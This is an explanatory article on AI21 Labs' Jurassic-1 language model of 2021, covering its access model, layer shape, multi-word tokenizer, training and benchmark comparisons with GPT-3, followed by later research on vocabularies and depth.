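# Jurassic-1: AI21 Labs' 178-billion-parameter language model of 2021

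## Large language models and who could use them before August 2021

Jurassic-1 is a family of English language models that the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened to the public on August 11, 2021. Its largest member, J1-Jumbo, has 178 billion parameters, slightly more than the 175 billion of GPT-3, which the San Francisco company OpenAI had presented in May 2020. The two models are alike in most respects. In the company's white paper, *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) call their models a baseline and name GPT-3 as the inspiration. The companies differed more in how they admitted users, since OpenAI chose from a queue of applicants while AI21 let anyone sign up.

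### Tokens, parameters and prompts

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, come from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be part of a word, a word or, in Jurassic-1, sometimes a whole phrase. In its report on Jurassic-1's launch, the technology news site VentureBeat used the sentence "Once in a while I like to visit New York City". GPT-3 splits it into 11 tokens, one for each word, and Jurassic-1 splits it into 4.

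Given the first ten tokens of a text, "Once in a while I like to visit New York", GPT-3 calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. "City" should get a high probability and "potato" one close to zero. To write text, the program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

The calculation depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the start they are arbitrary, and "City" does no better than "potato". The training software compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and shifts the parameters slightly so that the right token becomes likelier. It does this over hundreds of billions of tokens, and nobody has to label anything, since every ordinary sentence supplies its own answers. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_N, training looks for the parameters θ that maximize

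$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}; \theta)$$

The loss is the same sum with its sign reversed, averaged over the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. If the model gives "City" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the total before averaging. At a probability of 0.8, it adds 0.22.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. For example, the model might continue "Once in a while I like to visit" with "New York City". A prompt can also set a task. If it consists of an instruction to translate into French followed by an English sentence, the most likely continuation is a French translation. Researchers call this zero-shot use. In few-shot use, the prompt gives several other English sentences with their translations before the sentence to be translated. Neither use changes the model's parameters.

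### GPT-3 and the expectation that size would pay

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular job by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested how much of this training a prompt could replace. The largest model in the study, GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type. Its prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 worked examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several, the last a record for models that answer without looking anything up.

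Comparisons across model sizes led people to expect more from larger models. Brown and colleagues trained a series of models from 125 million parameters upward and averaged their results on 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster, apparently because larger models made better use of the examples in their prompts. Brown and colleagues warn that the average is a rough guide. Even the full GPT-3 did poorly with examples on some tests, such as the reading-comprehension set RACE.

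Research on scaling also favoured larger models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used. They also worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best model size grows as the computation to the power 0.73 and the best amount of text to the power 0.27. On that reasoning, a laboratory with ten times the computing power should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on less than twice as much text.

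Under the same scaling laws, however, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only a few percent, so a laboratory that wants a visible gain has to make its model several times larger. J1-Jumbo has only 1.7% more parameters than GPT-3, which ought to make no measurable difference. Results in Korean are consistent with this. In *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested models from the internet company Naver on questions about a passage of text. The share of exactly right answers rose from 8.9% at 137 million parameters to 66.0% at 13 billion, but a further sixfold increase, to 82 billion, raised it only to 69.3%.

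### OpenAI's waiting list

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers. On June 11, 2020, it announced an API through which a customer's software could send the model a prompt and receive a continuation. The API began as a private beta that was initially free and planned to last two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Developers had to request access, which OpenAI granted gradually; the news article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* called this "drip-feeding".

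OpenAI (2020) gave several reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. It needed the income, and few outsiders could have afforded to run so large a model. It also wanted to limit misuse. A company can cut off a customer who uses an API for spam, harassment or disinformation, but it cannot recall a published model. It can also widen API access gradually as it learns what customers do. OpenAI therefore put developers on a waiting list for permission to experiment, and required a review before an application could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users were and how freely they could generate text, since open-ended applications were the easiest to abuse.

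Demand for access to GPT-3 far exceeded what OpenAI offered. By September 22, 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft, it had received tens of thousands of applications for the API. It also reported tens of thousands of applicants to a separate program for academics, which it was starting with a very limited number of researchers. OpenAI (2021) did not remove the API's waiting list until November 2021, three months after Jurassic-1 was released.

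### AI21 Labs

Yoav Shoham, Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua founded AI21 Labs in 2017. Shoham was a professor of AI at Stanford University and Goshen a serial entrepreneur. Shashua taught computer science at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and ran Mobileye, a maker of self-driving technology that Intel had bought for $15.4 billion. The company, based in Tel Aviv, stayed out of public view until October 2019. Its first product, in 2020, was Wordtune, a writing assistant that suggests other ways to phrase a sentence. AI21 used its own language models in Wordtune before it offered such models to anyone else.

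AI21 Labs was a small company to be training a model of this size. In August 2021, VentureBeat put its funding at $34.5 million and its staff at around 40, while Globes' *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3* gave $35 million and 60 employees. The funding figures match after rounding, but the staff counts differ, and neither outlet explains how it counted. VentureBeat's *Nvidia makes massive language model available to enterprises* (2021) cites estimates of $4.6 million to $12 million for training GPT-3. AI21's total funding would have covered about three to seven such runs if it had spent nothing on salaries.

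### Larger models that outsiders could not use

GPT-3 was no longer the largest language model when AI21 launched Jurassic-1. Three models announced in the spring and early summer of 2021 had more parameters.

| Model | Builder and date | Parameters | Main languages | Type | Use by outsiders in August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, April 2021 | 207 billion | Chinese | Dense | No service; research paper and code |
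| HyperCLOVA | Naver, May 2021 | 204 billion | Korean | Dense | No service; Naver used it in its own search engine |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Chinese and English | Sparse | No service |

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) report in *PanGu-α* that their dense model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and they call their models under-trained. Their few-shot tests cover only the smaller versions, with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. The figure of 204 billion parameters for HyperCLOVA, the other dense model, comes from NAVER's announcement of May 25. The largest version that Kim and colleagues documented that September had 82 billion.

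Wu Dao 2.0 has almost ten times as many parameters as J1-Jumbo, but comparing the counts is misleading because Wu Dao 2.0 is a sparse model. In a dense model such as GPT-3, practically every parameter is used to process every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, has many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to one or a few of them. In the sentence about New York, "visit" might go to one expert and "York" to another, while the remaining experts do nothing. A sparse model's parameter count therefore measures what the model stores, but is a poor guide to how much calculation each prediction takes.

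Tsinghua KEG, a group at Tsinghua University that worked on Wu Dao, reports in *GLM-130B* that Wu Dao began as a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters, which its builders extended with 480 experts. If each token goes to a single expert, processing it involves roughly the original 4.8 billion parameters, while J1-Jumbo uses about 37 times as many.

The idle experts are still useful. Fedus and Zoph (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, trained sparse models up to seven times faster than dense ones with the same computing resources. But when they scaled up to a trillion parameters, they reported a fourfold speed-up over T5-XXL, a dense model with only 11 billion. Tsinghua KEG states that sparse models do worse than dense models of the same size. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, say more cautiously that it is unclear whether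 the two types are equally effective per parameter. Either way, ranking sparse and dense models together by parameter count means little.

### Was Jurassic-1 "the world's largest"?

In its press release, AI21 Labs called J1-Jumbo "the world's largest and most sophisticated language model", and Globes reported this as the company's claim. AI21 Labs' launch post, *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*, more cautiously described J1-Jumbo as the largest model "ever released for general use by developers".

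The press release's claim about size was wrong. Wu Dao 2.0 had more parameters than J1-Jumbo, and even among dense models, PanGu-α had 29 billion more. The objection that PanGu-α needed more training doesn't change which model was larger.

AI21's claim about J1-Jumbo's size would have been correct if limited to dense English models. PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA were larger but were not English models. Fedus and Zoph's trillion-parameter models were trained on C4, a collection of English web text, but they were sparse rather than dense. J1-Jumbo had only 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3, all because of its larger vocabulary. By Lieber and colleagues' figures, J1-Jumbo uses 3.6 billion parameters for its list of tokens, while GPT-3 uses about 0.6 billion for a list a fifth as long.

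This record lasted two months, until Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG on October 11, 2021. It was a dense model with 530 billion parameters, trained mainly on English text. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* described it as three times the size of the largest existing model of its type.

The launch post's version was more accurate. In August 2021, outsiders could not use the three larger Asian models through a service, and GPT-3 was smaller and had a waiting list. Abhishek Iyer, the founder of a text-mining company, tried J1-Jumbo for VentureBeat in September and called it the largest English model yet available to the general public. In *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum discussion from the time of the launch, one commenter thought the public API was the only interesting thing about Jurassic-1. The commenter argued that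 other models had matched GPT-3 but "came and went" because hardly anyone could use them.

The announcement of Megatron-Turing offered no access to outsiders. In November 2021 Nvidia began to supply companies with the code and an untrained version of the model, but customers still had to train it themselves, which was expensive. Nvidia and Microsoft had used 560 servers with eight processors each for the training, and a single cluster of the kind Nvidia recommended for this work cost between $7 million and $60 million. Nvidia did not announce a cloud API that included the trained model until September 2022, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Launches Large Language Model Cloud Services* (2022). Early access was to start the following month, and developers had to apply for it. Nvidia later counted just over 60 customers in the early-access program.

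## How Jurassic-1 was designed and trained

AI21 Labs mostly followed the method OpenAI had published for GPT-3, but made two main changes in J1-Jumbo. It gave the model fewer but wider layers, and a vocabulary about five times as large that includes whole phrases. Both changes made the model faster. It is harder to tell whether they also improved its answers, because AI21 made both at once and trained on its own data.

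### Depth, width and the parameter count

Both models are Transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. A Transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using a table with one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a self-attention step adds information from earlier positions to each vector, so that in GPT-3 the vector for "York" can reflect the "New" before it. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the output of the last layer. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the vectors.

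| | J1-Jumbo | GPT-3 | J1-Large | GPT-3 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 76 | 96 | 32 | 32 |
| Width | 13,824 | 12,288 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Vocabulary | 256K | 50K | 256K | 50K |
| Parameters in the layers (billions) | 174.3 | 173.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Parameters in the token table (billions) | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Published total (billions) | 178 | 175 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

The parameter counts follow from the shapes. In a standard layer, self-attention uses four matrices of width × width, and the feed-forward step uses two that are four times as large, which makes 12 × width² per layer. The token table adds one vector per vocabulary entry. For L layers, width d and a vocabulary of V tokens, the total is therefore about

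$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2 + V d$$

J1-Jumbo's layers have 12 × 76 × 13,824², or about 174.3 billion, parameters, while GPT-3's have 173.9 billion. J1-Jumbo is slightly larger overall, and nearly all of the difference comes from its token table.

### Why AI21 chose 76 layers

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a model's shape hardly matters as long as its size stays the same. But in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argued that every parameter budget has a best depth. Their group at the Hebrew University included Amnon Shashua, a co-founder of AI21, and Or Sharir, who later co-wrote the Jurassic-1 white paper.

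Their theory concerns how well a network can relate different parts of a text. If the input positions are split into two equal groups, A and B, the separation rank is the smallest number of terms needed to write the network's output as a sum in which each term is a function of A multiplied by a function of B. If the rank is 1, the network cannot take into account whether the words in A fit those in B. Levine and colleagues proved, for a simplified Transformer without its non-linear steps, that the rank at first grows double-exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Once the number of layers passes log₃ of the width, extra layers and extra width help about equally.

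For a width of 13,824, that threshold is about 9 layers, so the theorem alone can't explain a choice of 76. The number came from experiments. Levine and colleagues trained ordinary Transformers with 6 to 48 layers and up to about 600 million parameters, and looked for the width at which a deeper network began to beat a shallower one of equal size. That width grew exponentially with depth, as the theory had led them to expect:

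$$\log d = 5.039 + 0.0555\,L$$

They also found, though the theory had not predicted it, that a network could be too deep for its size and do worse than a shallower, wider one with as many parameters. They therefore took the curve to show the best depth for each size. By this estimate, 80 layers suit a model of about 165 billion parameters, and GPT-3's 96 layers would suit one of 1.17 trillion. For GPT-3's actual size, they projected that 80 layers and a width of 13,500 would be best.

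This projection extends to models almost 300 times larger than the largest network trained in the study, but AI21 still based J1-Jumbo's design on it. By the same formula, 76 layers would best suit a model of about 100 billion parameters, so J1-Jumbo is slightly too shallow for its size, though much closer to the recommended depth than GPT-3 is.

Lieber and colleagues attribute the difference between 76 and 80 layers to hardware. Each layer divides its self-attention among parallel units called heads, and the layer's width is the number of heads times the size of each. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations work best if the head size is a multiple of 8. The heads must also divide evenly among the GPUs that share a layer, and the layers must split into groups that need equal computation.

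The white paper doesn't work through these constraints, but arithmetic suggests how they led to 76 layers. J1-Jumbo has 96 heads, like GPT-3. With 96 heads and a head size that is a multiple of 8, the widths nearest to 13,500 are 13,056 and 13,824. At 80 layers, these widths would give about 164 and 183 billion parameters, excluding the token table. Reducing the depth to 76 layers at a width of 13,824 gives 174.3 billion, almost exactly GPT-3's figure.

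AI21 did not apply the theory to its smaller model, J1-Large. Levine and colleagues projected that a model of 6.7 billion parameters would work best with 54 layers, but J1-Large has the same 32 layers and the same width as its GPT-3 counterpart. More layers would have made it slower, whereas for J1-Jumbo the theory favored fewer layers, which also made the model faster.

Fewer layers save time because a GPU must compute layers one after another but can do many of the calculations within a layer at once. The gain should be largest when the model generates text, because it then handles one token at a time and leaves much of the GPU idle. When Lieber and colleagues compared J1-Jumbo's design with GPT-3's on the same hardware, J1-Jumbo's was 1.5% faster per training step, 7% faster in batch inference, where the model processes many texts together, and up to 23% faster in generating text. J1-Jumbo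 has 21% fewer layers, so the largest gain is close to what one would expect if the number of layers alone determined the time. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in later models, whose response time rises linearly with the number of layers at a fixed width.

### A vocabulary with whole phrases

GPT-3's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes, each roughly one English letter, and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. It might join "t" and "h", and later "th" and "e". The program normally splits the text at spaces first, so no token can extend beyond a word.

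AI21 removed that limit by letting tokens cross word boundaries. It built the vocabulary with SentencePiece, a tokenizer program, and included pieces of words such as "tion", whole words such as "cat", and phrases such as "ever so slightly" and "National Public Radio". The tokenizer represents anything outside the vocabulary as single bytes. Lieber and colleagues give the vocabulary size as 256K, and 262,144 entries (256 × 1,024) best fits the 3.6 billion parameters they report for the embedding table. AI21 rounded the size to 250,000 in its publicity.

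In its launch post, AI21 Labs called Jurassic-1's vocabulary the first to include multi-word tokens. The white paper cites earlier work that added phrases to vocabularies, and claims only that, to AI21's knowledge, nobody had done so in a model of this scale.

Lieber and colleagues measured the benefit in tokens per byte on five collections of English text, and separately on computer code and scientific papers in LaTeX.

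| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English text | LaTeX papers and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 32K | 0.256 | 0.372 |
| GPT-3 | 50K | 0.227 | 0.369 |
| Jurassic-1 | 256K | 0.163 | 0.290 |

Jurassic-1 uses 0.163 tokens per byte of English text and GPT-3 uses 0.227, so Jurassic-1 needs 28% fewer tokens for the same text. A full prompt of 2,048 tokens therefore holds 39% more text, about 12,600 bytes instead of 9,000, which leaves room for more worked examples. The reduction in tokens is 32% for books, 23% for Wikipedia and 20% for code. The sentence about New York City, which needs 64% fewer tokens, overstates the usual reduction.

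Fewer tokens also mean less computation. Most of a layer's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the part of self-attention that compares tokens with one another grows with the square of that number. AI21 estimated that the tokenizer alone made the model up to 1.4 times as fast, and that the tokenizer and the new shape together made it nearly 1.8 times as fast. The second figure looks slightly too high, since multiplying the separate speedups of 1.39 and 1.23 gives 1.71, and the 23% gain from the new shape was a best case.

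Most of the saving must come from the multi-word phrases in the vocabulary rather than from the vocabulary's size. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) calculated the fewest tokens a tokenizer could use if no token crossed a space. The average word in their sample took up 4.68 bytes, so even a vocabulary containing every word would need 0.214 tokens per byte. AI21 used different texts, but GPT-3's 0.227 is already near that limit and Jurassic-1's 0.163 is far below it.

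The large vocabulary requires more memory for the token table and more computation, because the model has to calculate probabilities for five times as many tokens at every step. Lieber and colleagues call this overhead negligible for large models. The table makes up only 2% of the parameters in J1-Jumbo, but 14% in the smaller J1-Large.

### Training

AI21 trained J1-Jumbo on 300 billion tokens of publicly available text, chosen partly to match the mixture that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. According to VentureBeat, the sources included Wikipedia, news publications, the question-and-answer network StackExchange and the film-subtitle collection OpenSubtitles.

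GPT-3 was also trained on 300 billion tokens, but each of Jurassic-1's tokens covered more text. If the efficiency figures for English hold for the training data, J1-Jumbo was trained on about 1.84 trillion bytes and GPT-3 on about 1.32 trillion. Even at the ratio for LaTeX papers and code, J1-Jumbo would have been trained on 27% more text than GPT-3. The extra text required almost no extra computation, because the number of tokens and the size of the layers were practically the same.

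The work took more than 800 GPUs and many months. At two bytes per parameter, J1-Jumbo fills 356 gigabytes, while the largest GPUs of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory. Five of them could barely have stored the model, with little room left for the intermediate results that training also has to keep. AI21 combined several ways of dividing the job:

- In data parallelism, groups of GPUs hold copies of the model and process different texts at the same time.
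- In model parallelism, several GPUs share the calculations within a layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold successive groups of layers and pass their results along.
- Sharding spreads the optimizer's state, the running record that the training software uses to adjust the parameters, over many GPUs.

To train Jurassic-1, AI21 built on two existing software packages, Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Lieber and colleagues mention hardware failures, numbers too large for the computer's format and attention heads that did nothing, but do not describe how they dealt with these problems.

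AI21 Labs took the training settings from GPT-3. J1-Jumbo's learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters, rose gradually to a base value of 0.00006 over the first 375 million tokens. The batch size, the amount of text used for each step, grew from 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million over the first few billion tokens. At the full batch size, 300 billion tokens amount to about 94,000 steps.

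AI21's white paper does not give the share of each source in the training data, the rules for filtering it, the type of GPU, or the exact duration or cost of training. Yoav Shoham told VentureBeat that the GPUs belonged to a public cloud service but did not name it. The company declined to say what it had done to reduce bias and had no plans to release the source code.

The most serious gap in the evidence for the design is the lack of a controlled comparison. Lieber and colleagues write that they "put the theory to test", but they report no model with GPT-3's shape trained on their own data. J1-Jumbo's test scores therefore reflect its shape, tokenizer and training text together, and only the speed measurements isolate the effect of the shape.

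### Large vocabularies and multi-word tokens since 2021

AI21 later chose a smaller vocabulary. Its first Jamba model uses a BPE tokenizer with 64K tokens, a quarter as many as Jurassic-1 has. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) lists the vocabulary among the model's standard details.

Other developers moved to larger vocabularies. In 2025, Liu and colleagues cited vocabularies of 130K for Meta's Llama 3, 200K for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 250K for Google's Gemma. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) concluded from experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters that larger models need larger vocabularies, and that Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters should have had at least 216K tokens instead of 32K. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also supports AI21's point about overhead, describing the overhead of the token table as negligible above 100 billion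 parameters.

However, a more efficient tokenizer doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) enlarged an Arabic vocabulary from 32K to 128K, which cut tokens per word from 1.37 to 1.10 but did not reliably improve a one-billion-parameter model's results on Arabic tasks. Evidence at Jurassic-1's vocabulary size comes from small models. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) tested a vocabulary of 262K tokens on models of at most 2.3 billion parameters, in runs so short that the largest vocabulary may not have had enough training.

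Fewer models adopted multi-word tokens at first. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a report on a language model for finance, describes a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens that could include spaces, for much the same reason as AI21's, which was to fit more information into fewer tokens. Liu and colleagues identify both models' method as unigram tokenization, which assigns each token a probability and looks for the most probable way to split a text. Simply letting BPE tokens cross word boundaries works badly, because BPE's early merges tend to join the end of one word to the beginning of the next.

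SuperBPE avoids this by first learning tokens within words and then allowing phrases. Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test of the kind AI21 had not. They trained models of 8 billion parameters with the same 200K vocabulary size and amount of computation, changing only the tokenizer. The SuperBPE version that scored best needed 0.164 tokens per byte, against 0.224 for ordinary BPE, almost the same gap as between Jurassic-1 and GPT-3. Average accuracy on 30 tasks rose from 39.8% to 43.8%, and using the model took 27% less computation.

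This is good evidence for AI21's idea, though the gains in accuracy were uneven. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 12 multiple-choice tasks, where it averaged almost 10 points. On the other 18, the published scores rose by about 0.3 points on average. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.6%. Another SuperBPE setting compressed text even more but raised the overall average less, by 3.1 points.

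Multi-word tokens also complicate comparisons between models. Researchers often score text prediction per byte instead of per token to cancel out differences between tokenizers, as AI21 did when comparing Jurassic-1 with GPT-3. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this does not fully remove the differences. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability needs log₂ V bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size, so its score per byte depends only on the tokenizer. By this formula, such a model would need about 2.9 bits per byte for English with Jurassic-1's tokenizer and 3.5 with GPT-3's (lower is better). Training may remove this advantage. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a gap of 0.88 bits per byte between untrained models with the BPE and SuperBPE tokenizers, but in the trained models of Liu and colleagues the two scores were almost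 equal, at 0.747 and 0.748.

In *Faster Superword Tokenization*, Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026) have since built a vocabulary of phrases from a gigabyte of text in about ten minutes, more than 600 times faster than before.

### Depth against width since 2021

Later research gives less support to AI21's other choice. In the closest study, *The Depth Delusion* (2026), Fahim and Karim trained 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that width should grow much faster than depth. In their largest comparison, a model with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.298, lower than the 2.417 of a narrower model with 64 layers. But the deeper model was probably also somewhat smaller, since they give its size as both 6.38 billion and 7.08 billion parameters, and the first figure fits its shape. Their formula for the greatest useful depth gives about 23 layers for both J1-Jumbo and GPT-3, but it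 is hard to trust at that scale because it gives 19 layers for a width at which their own best model had 40.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) used published results from the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained in many sizes, to estimate a different optimum, a width-to-depth ratio of about 64. GPT-3's ratio is 128 and J1-Jumbo's is 182, so by this estimate GPT-3 was already too wide and AI21 moved further from the optimum. The penalty is small, though. Between ratios of about 20 and 180, the part of the loss that a better model could remove rises by less than 5%, and J1-Jumbo is at the edge of that range.

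Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* that the best depth grows roughly as the 0.46 power of model size, so depth should grow faster than width. Their largest models had 50 million parameters, about 3,500 times fewer than J1-Jumbo, so the result is weak evidence about the best shape at AI21's scale.

Studies of what the layers do help explain why the choice matters so little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the second half of a model's layers does not build on what the earlier layers computed. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. If so, exchanging 20 of GPT-3's layers for extra width should do little harm. This explanation differs from the theory AI21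 followed, in which each added layer relates the parts of a text in more complex ways until the model's width becomes the limit.

The disadvantage of deep models may also depend on how developers train them. *Don't be lazy* (2025) presents CompleteP, a method for adjusting settings such as the learning rate to a model's depth. With CompleteP, even models with a width-to-depth ratio of about 10 came close to the best compute efficiency.

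## How Jurassic-1 compared with GPT-3 in tests, 2021 to 2022

J1-Jumbo and the original GPT-3 were about equally good at most tasks. They tied on average in AI21's own tests and ranked next to each other in Stanford University's much larger comparison a year later. J1-Jumbo was better at predicting many kinds of text and apparently worse at trivia. These scores are now only of historical interest, since leading models answer nearly every question correctly in most of these tests.

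AI21 wrote a test suite, published it on GitHub and ran it on its own models and OpenAI's. It accessed GPT-3 through two services in OpenAI's API, Davinci and Curie. OpenAI's documentation did not give their sizes, so Lieber and colleagues inferred from the scores that Davinci was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and Curie the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

### Predicting text

The first test measured how well each model predicted documents from 19 collections. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Dividing by the number of tokens would have unfairly lowered Jurassic-1's score, because its tokens are longer. Suppose both models give "Once in a while I like to visit New York City" a log-probability of −22. The predictions are equally good, but GPT-3 would score −2 per token over its 11 tokens and Jurassic-1 −5.5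 over its 4. Per byte, both models score −0.49, because the sentence has 45 bytes regardless of the tokenizer.

| Collection | Curie | J1-Large | Davinci | J1-Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | −0.718 | −0.530 | −0.664 | −0.431 |
| Mathematics exercises | −0.989 | −0.734 | −0.950 | −0.719 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | −0.496 | −0.307 | −0.447 | −0.248 |
| Older books (Gutenberg) | −0.873 | −0.672 | −0.806 | −0.617 |
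| Web pages (PileCC) | −0.534 | −0.512 | −0.484 | −0.464 |
| Books (Books3) | −0.611 | −0.628 | −0.556 | −0.579 |
| Average of all 19 | −0.613 | −0.535 | −0.564 | −0.488 |

Scores closer to zero are better. J1-Jumbo's average score was −0.488, equivalent to giving each byte a probability of about 61%. Davinci's was −0.564, or about 57%. Davinci scored better on only three collections (Books3, philosophy papers and YouTube subtitles), and by small margins.

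The lead is uneven across the collections. The first four in the table account for 59% of it, and the two models were close on ordinary web pages. J1-Large also beat Davinci, both on average and on 11 of the 19 collections. Davinci has 23 times as many parameters and was well ahead of J1-Large on the tasks described below. Familiarity with particular kinds of text probably explains much of this pattern. AI21's training sources included StackExchange and OpenSubtitles, both of which are also test collections, and Lieber and colleagues do not report removing test documents from the training data.

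### Ten tasks without examples

AI21 used zero-shot accuracy as its main measure because it does not depend on which examples a tester puts in the prompt. The company took ten tasks from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and imitated the paper's prompt formats.

| Task | What the model must do | Questions | Davinci | J1-Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Answer hard school science questions | 1,172 | 50.2% | 48.1% |
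| ARC-Easy | Answer easier science questions | 2,376 | 69.2% | 67.1% |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 3,270 | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| HellaSwag | Choose how a description continues | 10,042 | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| PIQA | Choose a practical way to do something | 1,838 | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| RACE-high | Answer high-school reading questions | 3,498 | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| RACE-middle | Answer middle-school reading questions | 1,436 | 56.0% | 56.6% |
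| RTE | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 277 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a story | 1,871 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Winogrande | Work out whom or what a word refers to | 1,267 | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Average | | | 66.7% | 66.7% |

J1-Jumbo beat GPT-3 on three tasks, tied on two and lost on five. Lieber and colleagues write that their models were "on par or better" in all cases, which fits the averages but not the individual tasks.

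The tie also depends heavily on RTE, by far the smallest test. J1-Jumbo led by 5.4 points on RTE, or 15 of its 277 questions, and chance alone typically shifts a score by about 3 points on a test that small. Without RTE, GPT-3 Davinci averages 67.8% and J1-Jumbo 67.1%.

Even that lead is smaller than the effect of trivial changes in the prompt. Lieber and colleagues gave J1-Jumbo the same questions in six formats, which differed only in their labels ("Question:" and "Answer:", the same words in lower case, or "Q:" and "A:") and in whether one or two line breaks separated the parts. Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 49.7% on ARC-Challenge and from 66.1% to 68.0% on ARC-Easy, and varied by about one point on the two RACE tests. The best format would have closed most of the gap to Davinci on ARC-Challenge, but Lieber and colleagues saw similar variation in GPT-3, so a better format might have raised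 Davinci's score too.

Among the smaller models, J1-Large did better than Curie, averaging 62.0% to Curie's 60.6% and leading on seven of the ten tasks. J1-Large has the same shape as Curie, so any real advantage must come from its tokenizer or its training text. J1-Jumbo also had AI21's tokenizer, plus a new shape that AI21 chose by following a theory of depth and width, but it gained nothing over Davinci. Although the comparison is not controlled, it gives no sign that the new shape improved the answers.

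### More examples in the prompt

AI21 claimed that Jurassic-1 had an advantage over GPT-3 in few-shot learning because its prompt could fit more worked examples. On tasks where extra examples help, Jurassic-1 should do better even if it learns no more from each example than GPT-3 does.

Lieber and colleagues tested this on two classification tasks. In DBpedia-14 the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, and in TREC-6 it sorts questions into six types. They increased the number of examples to 28 for DBpedia-14 and 95 for TREC-6, more than GPT-3's prompt could hold. The additional examples made J1-Large more accurate than Curie.

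AI21 published curves for only these two models and two datasets, not for J1-Jumbo and Davinci. It also chose tasks likely to show the benefit, since a model needs to see several examples of each category. Lieber and colleagues say that question answering usually needs only a few examples and that too many can reduce accuracy. They expected larger gains in paraphrasing and summarizing, but did not test these because measuring the quality of the results would have required human judges.

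### Stereotypes

AI21 also ran StereoSet, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. Some items ask it to complete a sentence and others to choose the sentence that comes next. Each offers a stereotyped option, an option that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one. The language score (LM) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant option to the irrelevant one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score rewards models that do well on both:

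$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LM} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

J1-Jumbo had a language score of 86.9 and a stereotype score of 60.7, which give a combined score of 86.9 × (100 − 60.7) / 50, or 68.3. Davinci's combined score was 66.3. The smaller models scored higher, with 73.5 for J1-Large and 69.8 for Curie, because they chose the stereotype less often.

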